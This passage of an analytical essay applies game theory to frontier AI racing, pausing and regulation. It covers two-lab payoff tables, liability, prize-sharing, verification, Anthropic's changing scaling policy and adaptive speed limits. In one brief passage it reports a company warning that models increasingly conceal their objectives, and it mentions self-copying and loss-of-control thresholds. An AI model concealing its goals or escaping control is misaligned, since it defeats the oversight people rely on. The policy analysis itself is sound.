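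That reasoning is sound if the belief is correct. But two equally careful laboratories could each believe this about the other, and both would then scale early for the sake of safety.

### When both laboratories can choose

The chance r is a fixed number in the calculations above, whereas in Tan's model it arises from the game, since each player deploys because the other would. To see what difference this makes, suppose two identical laboratories face the base case. If both scale now, each has an even chance of winning the benefits, and any danger is common to both systems. If both wait, they learn whether the system is dangerous, and each has an even chance of being the one to scale it later. The payoffs to either laboratory are:

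| | Rival waits | Rival scales now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 45 | −0.1L |
| Scale now | 100 − 0.1L | 50 − 0.1L |

If the rival scales, scaling too is better by 50, whatever the loss L is. This is Tan's result. If the rival waits, waiting is better when L is above 550.

With the usual loss of 400, the laboratories face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by scaling, whether or not the other scales, so both end up with 10, although both would have had 45 by waiting. With a loss of 1,000, they face a *coordination game*. Each would wait if it expected the other to wait and scale if it expected the other to scale, so they might settle on the worse outcome, in which both scale and each is left with −50.

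Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reach the same conclusion for two countries. Each develops AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost of c. Mutual restraint is stable if:

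c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. If the winner takes 100, the loser gets nothing, and a country that doesn't accelerate always loses, the shared cost has to exceed 50. The corresponding figure in the base case is an expected loss of 55. It is higher because waiting also costs 10, and each laboratory bears half of that on average.

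Mutual acceleration is stable too, however large the loss. The two papers therefore agree about what a country should do if its rival is sure to race, but disagree about whether that is the right case to consider. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the decision before a race begins, while in the actual race the opponent's acceleration is the default. That is a claim about how rivals will behave, and it doesn't follow from the loss dropping out of an equation. Tan compares going first only with coming second, and leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys.

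A laboratory needs less trust in its rival to wait when the danger is greater. With a loss of 1,000, it should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will scale is below 47%. With a loss of 5,000, the threshold is 90%. Even laboratories that are quite suspicious of each other can therefore both wait if the danger is great enough, provided that both recognise it. If one of them thinks the loss would be 400, it will scale, and the other will expect it to.

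In a multi-round version of the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues add the returns that countries earn from ordinary AI before anyone develops AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady development yields more than accelerating alone and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. As AGI comes closer, these interim returns matter less. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a worse case, where each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. The prospect of new weapons or preemptive strikes makes that rivalry more unstable, but accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

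### Races in which firms adjust their speed

A laboratory can also slow down without stopping, or spend more on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The laboratories with a loss of 1,000 are in this position if they both scale.

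Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. Two firms choose their speed at every moment and can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits. The outcome depends on how strongly a firm's progress raises its own profits, α, and how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, β. In their example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half:

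| Danger of racing (average rate of disaster) | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing, or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing |

In this model, greater danger does deter scaling. The risk comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that slows down makes everybody safer until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce the risk, because the rival deploys the same dangerous system at the same moment. Which model fits AI better depends largely on how far apart the leading developers are.

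Faster safety research also helps. If it advanced at 90% of top speed, the limits would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may still race when the danger is one society would find intolerable. Restraint is also easier to start early, because once safety has fallen far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, and so keeps racing even in the more cooperative outcome.

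Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the harm from racing by adding competitors to the 18-month scenario from the work on risk ceilings. If one rule set the same research share for all three laboratories, at the level best for them jointly, they would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

Gan assumes the 18 months and infers from them how much the laboratories care about winning. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for the harm to other laboratories would explain refusing that month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to the contest for first place. The model would therefore count anything else that makes laboratories hurry, such as a belief that the risk is far below 75%,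 as competition. When Gan assumes a risk of 25% at full speed, the share of the extra risk that the contest explains falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't explain the assumed speed.

### How large the leads are

The chance r depends on how long the laboratory waits and how far behind its rivals are. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If that is right, a foreign rival would be unlikely to overtake the leader during a two-month delay for testing, but quite likely to during a two-year pause.

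These are one forecasting group's judgements about countries. The gap between companies in the same country may be much smaller, and it is hard to measure from outside because companies wait a while before releasing their newest models. In at least one case in 2026, there was no lead to protect, because a competitor's model, Kimi K2.7, could already do what had led the US government to have Fable 5 withdrawn in June.

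A lead is also valuable because it gives a laboratory time to test. A laboratory six months ahead can spend four months testing and still be first. If it never intends to use its lead this way, it can't justify scaling now by saying it needs the lead for safety.

### Whether rivals would follow a pause

Several heads of AI companies have said they would like to slow down if the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it would be "very hard" to reach an agreement to slow down that was enforceable on both sides. After Amodei argued in September for slowing development, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI voiced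 support.

These statements suggest that the leaders see themselves in a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but they are weak evidence of what any company would do if a rival paused. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that firms in a race have a selfish reason to want industry-wide rules, because common rules relieve the pressure to keep up. A company can sincerely support such rules and still intend to race until they take effect. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

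No leading company has yet paused long enough to show how the others would respond, so the best available evidence comes from models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow too. In Gan's model, competitors only partly match the slowdown, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit than it would if the same rule bound everyone.

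Even a partial response by a rival could change the decision. Suppose the rival would scale with probability 0.4 if it thought the laboratory was racing, but only 0.2 if it saw the laboratory wait. At 0.4, waiting is worth 38 and scaling now is better. At 0.2, waiting is worth 64 and is slightly better than scaling. A laboratory that treats its rivals' plans as fixed may therefore race when waiting would have been better.

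Tan expects that even a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would fail to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the two-laboratory game, though, a warning that raised the estimated chance of danger from 10% to more than 13.3% would make mutual waiting stable at the usual loss of 400. The cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026 helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but that doesn't show that they made any company slow down.

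### Liability

One way to change the game is to make the laboratory that causes a disaster pay for it. The shared loss then no longer drops out of the comparison between scaling and waiting, because the laboratory that comes second doesn't pay. Suppose that, in the two-laboratory game with a loss of 400, the laboratory whose system causes the harm must pay an extra M. If M is above 150, each laboratory will wait as long as it expects the other to. M must exceed 1,000 for waiting to be better even when the rival scales.

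In the earlier example, the laboratory was worth only 100, so it couldn't pay either amount, and nobody could collect after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. The liability would have to be 2D, the combined loss of both players, to make them wait as long as society would want. Tan concedes that no company or government could post that much against global ruin, and thinks liability would work better for disasters that people could survive.

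The required sum may be smaller than Tan suggests. Under the formula behind 2D, the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposal it would forfeit the money for any uncertified deployment. If a loss of 400 to each player has a probability of 0.1, Tan's formula requires a liability of 800, but a forfeit that the developer was certain to pay would need to be only 80. For very large disasters, the developer might be unable to afford even a tenth of the sum, and the scheme would still need certifiers who could recognise a dangerous system.

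### Sharing the prize

Another approach is to reduce the disadvantage of coming second. If the two laboratories agreed to split the benefits equally whoever scaled first, a laboratory that scaled while its rival waited would get 10 instead of 60. Neither would gain by going first, because each would still get 45 if both waited. If its rival scaled, a laboratory would get 10 whether or not it scaled too.

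Tan calculates the share that the second player must receive for the race to start no earlier than society would want. With a deployment cost of 10, a loss of 400 and a 10% chance of disaster, this share is about 44%. It approaches one half as the loss grows. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI after it arrives.

Tan's race is so intense because the winner would dominate everyone else, but that dominance would also let the winner break an agreement to share profits. Such an agreement may work between companies under the same courts, but it would not address the main worry of countries that fear military defeat.

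In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War to propose making a country's AI systems, and whatever those systems depend on, more resilient, so that coming second would not be fatal. This remedy doesn't depend on the winner's promise. Greater resilience would raise B, the second country's payoff in the RAND model, and lower the shared cost at which restraint becomes stable. A country that expected to survive a rival's success would have less reason to hurry, though resilience wouldn't reduce the danger from a misaligned system.

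### Verified mutual limits

A common limit deals with the race most directly. If the loss is 400, the limit would give each laboratory 45 instead of 10. But either could still gain 15 by secretly breaking it, so each would need to know whether the other was complying and be able to respond if it was not.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a dangerous technology until they stop for good. How far they go depends on how quickly each detects that the other has stopped. If detection is immediate, neither goes beyond the point where it would want to stop if its rival's technology were frozen, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is too slow, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

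In the paper's example, disaster strikes about once per period on average while development continues. If both firms stop immediately, the outcome is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per period to each of them. If they race forever, it is worth 1.2 times that profit. Racing forever sustains itself only if firms take more than 15 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Even quite poor monitoring would be enough to prevent endless racing in this example, because racing is so bad for both firms.

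That changes if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. With slow detection, two rational firms could still agree to stop on a set date. Somewhat faster detection can break this agreement, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. A firm does better to stop first and rely on its rival to follow only when detection is faster still. An inspection scheme that is only moderately quick could therefore make things worse.

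Hidden models cause a similar problem for firms that agree to keep pace with safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before it deploys anything. For intermediate levels of danger, the agreement holds only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could work inside the companies and report on unreleased models.

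Better information could also cause a rush to deploy near the end of a race. Tan warns that a player who learns that its rival is about to deploy might release an unsafe system in self-defence, and recommends combining verification with prize-sharing to prevent this. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the jointly best pace. In reality, laboratories would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

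Governments could instead reduce the number of competitors or support a cautious public project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each can help in some circumstances. Restricting computing power has less predictable effects in their model, because firms with more resources always move faster but may also spend enough on safety to reduce the risk.

A limit that binds only one country's companies may still be worth having. Suppose that during a short delay there is a 30% chance that a domestic rival would scale and an independent 10% chance that a foreign one would. The combined chance, r, is 37%, so waiting is worth about 42 to the laboratory, and it scales now. If a national rule stops the domestic rival, r falls to 10% and waiting is worth 77, so the laboratory waits. A longer delay makes the foreign rival more likely to catch up, and once the chance of it scaling before the laboratory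 exceeds 23%, the laboratory is again better off scaling now.

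## Whether anyone would use the power to stop

The analysis so far assumes that a laboratory always acts on a warning, but real companies and governments may not. Let the *use rate*, e, be the probability that the decision-maker acts on a warning. A laboratory that waits then avoids the loss of 400 only if its test detects the danger and the decision-maker acts on the result. In the base case, waiting is worth 50 + 40qe, so the quasi-option value falls from 40q to 40qe. Since delay reduces the payoff by 10, waiting is better only if q times e exceeds 0.25.

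| Detection rate (q) | Waiting is better if the use rate exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 or less | never better |

If a laboratory has a perfect test but would act on only one warning in five, waiting is worth 58, less than the 60 from scaling now. Improving a test also adds less value for such a laboratory. Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 4 to the value of waiting if the laboratory would act on every warning, but only 0.8 if it would act on one in five.

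A laboratory may be more likely to act on a warning before a release than after it. Suppose detection is perfect and the laboratory could reverse a dangerous step 80% of the time if it tried. If it always acted on warnings, scaling now would be worth 92 and waiting 90. But suppose it would refuse to release a dangerous model 90% of the time, and would withdraw one that customers were already paying for only half of the time. Waiting is then worth 86 and scaling now 76. Being able to withdraw a model is therefore a poor substitute for waiting if the laboratory would be reluctant to do it.

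### Why a company might ignore a warning

A company that considers only its own payoff may have good reason to ignore a warning. Suppose it would gain the whole 100 from a safe system and is itself worth 100, so it can't lose more than that in a disaster. It will scale unless the probability of danger is above 50%, although society would want it to stop at anything above 20%.

A test might catch every dangerous system but also flag one safe system in six. After a flag, the probability of danger is 40%, so the company scales anyway. The test would add 25 to the value of waiting if the company stopped after a flag, but it adds nothing because the company doesn't. The same company would stop if the test flagged only dangerous systems. The detection rate alone therefore overstates the value of a test whose flags are ambiguous.

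Heavy financial commitments make this worse. If stopping would bankrupt the company, it loses its 100 whether it stops or causes a disaster, so it will scale unless disaster is certain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand and quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, so it could probably afford a few months' delay, but a pause of several years would be much harder to survive unless suppliers agreed to renegotiate.

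Investors are another source of pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the pressure for profits after Anthropic's stock market listing as a test of its founding commitment. Mowshowitz explains that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, so outside shareholders can't simply order it to scale. This makes impatient investors less able to lower the use rate, but the founders' own wish to win could still lower it. Mowshowitz also reads the company's share prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan.

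The evidence may also become harder to interpret. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns in its prospectus that models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its safety research. A warning might therefore come from systems that are under suspicion, which would give people who wanted to continue scaling a reason to doubt it.

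### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can try to make itself more likely to use its power to stop by promising in advance to do so. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, which stated that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

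Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It explains the change as a collective action problem, saying that if one company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, of which it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

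Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
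- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These commitments leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

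The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the company's risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers pose anyway. This check is useful because a company in a race has a strong incentive to use that argument.

Promises like these are also easy to change. Anthropic revised the policy eight times in under three years. In 2024, it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that leads to more evaluation, because it had decided that the original level of ability didn't require stronger safeguards. It revised the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the latest wording, the company wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if the overall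 pace of progress were steady or slowing, even if AI had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He also credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to pause.

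Some of the revisions may well have been right. A company that set a threshold in 2023 knew less then than it does now, and never changing the threshold would mean ignoring new information. But outsiders cannot easily tell an honest correction from a retreat. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust. Approval by someone with no stake in the next model would be better evidence that a change was a correction.

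### What happened when the threshold arrived

The automated-research threshold has since tested the policy in practice. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of AI progress at the baseline rate in one year, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely.

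*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted evidence and calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

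Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

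Under the policy, crossing this threshold calls for ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, more thorough alignment tests and outside review of risk reports. It calls for a pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors also holds. That may be the right response, because fast research doesn't prove that any particular model is dangerous. But it means that learning the threshold has been crossed is useful mainly for mitigation, not for deciding whether to scale.

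More public evidence could make warnings harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators could make the company more likely to use its power to stop by publishing a warning, though the company would still make the decision.

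### Who else can stop a model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capabilities, and also during development for models with "critical" capabilities. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A warning can change what OpenAI does. In response to evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026, the company moved the work to more secure environments but did not end it.

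The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level of capability. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

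Governments also have some power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably could not stop a training run.

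In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the June withdrawal of Anthropic's two models showed that the government could use export controls to similar effect. In October, Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a de facto licensing system.

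| Arrangement | Who decides | What they can stop | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training and release | The company's own judgement of risks and benefits |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Company leadership | Release, and development of the most dangerous models | Whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Internal governance body | Release | A safety case |
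| EU AI Act | European Commission | Availability in the EU | Its own evaluation or a breach of the rules |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals | No published safety standard |

The companies can act earliest and know the most, but they also have the most to lose by stopping. Governments have less to lose, but their powers apply mainly to the release of a model, and by then the model exists and its developer may already be using it.

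The value of waiting also depends on whether somebody has to act to stop a system or to approve it. Suppose tests reveal for certain whether a system is dangerous, but officials act on the result only half the time. If a laboratory may scale unless they object, waiting is worth 70. If it may scale only once they approve, waiting is worth 45, because half of the safe systems never get approval. If the loss from scaling a dangerous system is 2,000 instead of 400, waiting is worth −10 under the first rule and still 45 under the second. The two rules are equal at a loss of 900.

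Requiring approval is therefore better when the possible loss is very large and officials are unreliable. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, thinks companies whose systems might kill everyone should be legally barred from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear safety standards.

### A speed limit that adapts

A regulator also has to deal with companies that know more than it does. In the model of two-way learning described earlier, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company chooses how far to scale in each period and can never scale back. They also assume that the company always knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it is keener to scale than society is because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gain.

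They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company may scale up to that level without paying anything, but no further. The limit changes as the regulator learns more.

This rule gives the best guarantee against the worst case, meaning the company whose knowledge and preferences would turn out worst for society. The argument has two steps:

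1. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology directly. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then nothing could improve on the regulator's own choice.
2. The speed limit always achieves at least that much. If the company scales right up to the limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it must have had bad news or want to keep the option of stopping later. Since the company is keener to scale than society is, whatever makes it hold back is an even better reason for society to do so.

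Suppose that in the second period of the base case, the company gains 100 from a safe system but bears only 100 of the 400 loss from a dangerous one. The regulator thinks the chance of danger is 10%, so it allows the full step, which has an expected value of 50. If the company privately learns that the chance is 60%, it holds back and spares society an expected loss of 200. If it learns that the chance is 30%, it goes ahead, although society's expected loss is 50. The limit doesn't prevent that mistake, but society's expected value, averaged over everything the company might learn, is still at least 50.

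If the regulator instead thought the chance of danger was 25%, it would set the limit at zero. This would stop an uninformed company from scaling at an expected loss to society of 25. But guarding against the worst case in this way would also block a company that knows its system is safe.

The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes that the company learns only by developing the technology. Under that assumption, the best rule is a fixed fee and a hard quota on total development, with no further tax. With no tax on each extra step, the company remains free to respond to bad news, and the quota limits the harm if it doesn't. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota. The newer model adds learning from the passage of time, so its quota limits how far the company may go by each date.

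The quota protects against a problem called *weak optimism*. Suppose the company's estimate of the danger falls from 45% to 40% and then 35% as nothing goes wrong. The company keeps going because its estimate is always below 50%, but society would want it to stop until the estimate fell below 20%. In the 2024 model, a tax that rises in proportion to development can leave society with unlimited losses in such cases. This seems a realistic worry for AI, since a series of harmless releases may lower the estimate without lowering it enough to justify continuing.

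### What it means to need no commitment

A regulator that announces a rule may later want to change it, either because the technology has grown or because a company's behaviour has ruled out possibilities the rule was meant to cover. A company that expects the regulator to give way may also act to influence the next rule. The usual remedy is for the regulator to bind itself in advance, which is difficult for the same reasons Anthropic found it difficult.

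Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule *time-consistent* if the regulator would never want to replace it with one that was at least as good against every possible company and better against some. The adaptive speed limit is time-consistent because at every date it is already what the regulator would choose with its current information. They prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, it is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee.

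Other rules, such as charging companies less as they get closer to the limit, can match the guarantee when the regulator announces them. But the regulator would later do better by removing that incentive, because a company with doubts could then stop earlier.

This result is useful for an institution that can't make credible promises, but it doesn't show that a real regulator would enforce the limit. The regulator in the model wants what is best for society and can enforce the limit perfectly, so its use rate is 1 by assumption. A real government might raise the limit to help its own companies or to keep up with a foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

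### A slowdown or a full pause

Whether society should pause scaling entirely, rather than only limit its speed, depends partly on the use rate. In the version of the base case in which a laboratory can take any share of the scaling step, the best first share is 1 − 2q if the laboratory always acts on warnings, and 1 − 2qe if it acts on only a share e of them. If tests catch half of dangerous systems, a laboratory that always acts on warnings should take none of the step at first, and one that acts on half of the warnings should take half of the step.

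The less reliable laboratory gets to scale more because it would gain less by waiting, not because its scaling is safer. This may seem perverse. The better remedy is to raise the use rate.

A slowdown is probably easier to sustain than a pause. Companies can continue to sell better products, and nobody has to agree on a date to restart. People continue to learn from slightly more capable systems. But inspectors can more easily check whether a company has stopped training than whether it is training at the permitted rate. A slowdown also offers little protection if the danger appears suddenly at some level of capability, unless people use the extra time to find out where that level is.

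Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. This is some evidence about what people would have lost by pausing, but weaker evidence about whether the risk was worth taking, since nine out of ten laboratories in the base case would also scale without harm.

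With an adaptive limit, the regulator could allow slow growth while the evidence was good and none after a serious warning, instead of choosing one permanently. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the rule remains the best if people can use the time to make the technology safer as well as learn about it.

### One laboratory or all of them

A single laboratory can restrain itself without anyone else's agreement. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a leader uses its head start to work on safety, from dropping out of the race. The first of Anthropic's two remaining commitments is to burn a lead. A company that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research for everyone, but the companies still in the race remain as dangerous as before.

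Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes ahead, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither does. The first country can therefore reduce the risk to 10% only if its rival stops too.

The use rate gives another reason to prefer a common rule. Suppose three laboratories have the same system and receive the same warning, and society avoids the loss only if all three act on it. If each would act 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three would act 34% of the time. With tests that catch 60% of dangerous systems, waiting is then worth about 58 to society, less than the 60 from scaling now. If a single regulator with power over all three acted on the warning just half of the time, waiting would be worth 62. The laboratories' decisions would not really be independent, and one that stopped publicly might persuade the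 others to follow, but avoiding the loss would still depend on the laboratory least willing to stop.

Collective restraint has its own risks. Carlsmith worries most that international limits would concentrate power over AI or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country, where the state can already enforce rules on every company. He still thinks societies should "build the brakes", so that they can slow AI development if they get stronger evidence that they need to.

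### The option to wait before regulating

Opponents of early regulation also use the option argument. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulators hold an option too, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know which problems need a law. A new rule should therefore be worth more than the flexibility it gives up. Rinehart adds that the public would still be protected during the wait, because the US government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

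The reasoning is sound but incomplete. People know little about which rules will work but are still learning, and some laws are difficult to repeal because companies reorganise around them and agencies come to depend on them. The people who lose from a bad law may not know it, like patients who never receive a drug because nobody developed it. In the base case, a one-in-three chance that a temporary pause would become permanent was enough to cancel the benefit of waiting.

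But while the regulator waits, the companies don't. Some of their steps will also reduce what a later law could achieve, since no legislature can recall published weights or regain control of a system that has escaped. Which mistake is easier to reverse therefore depends on the particular law and the particular scaling step:

| Premature law | Premature scaling step | Easier to reverse |
|---|---|---|
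| Limit on training that expires after a year | Publishing a dangerous model's weights | The law |
| Permanent licensing system with its own agency | Releasing a hosted model to a few customers | The scaling step |
| Limit on training that expires after a year | Releasing a hosted model to a few customers | Either, if people act quickly |
| Permanent licensing system with its own agency | Losing control of a system | The law |

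Governments and companies can reverse some restraints quickly, as they did with the June restrictions and Anthropic's promise to pause. Neither was a statute, so they are weak evidence of how long a bad AI law would last. An expiry date makes a law easier to reverse, but a legislature can extend it, and no comparable clause could undo the theft of a model.

Rinehart's argument also assumes that regulators have the authority to act later. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but a warning is useless if nobody has the power or the will to act on it. Suppose tests are perfect and the use rate without a new law would be 0.2. The best choice is then to scale now, which is worth 60. If a law creating the power to stop dangerous systems raised the use rate to 0.8, waiting would be worth 82. The law would therefore be worth 22, even though it didn't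 specify in advance which systems to stop. If officials also wrongly blocked one safe system in ten, the law would still be worth 13.

The option argument is therefore strongest against laws that fix detailed technical requirements before anyone knows which ones matter, and much weaker against laws that require testing and reporting or create a power to stop. But the value of a power to stop depends on how good the tests are. If they caught only a quarter of dangerous systems, the same law would raise the value of waiting to just 58, and it would still be better to scale now.
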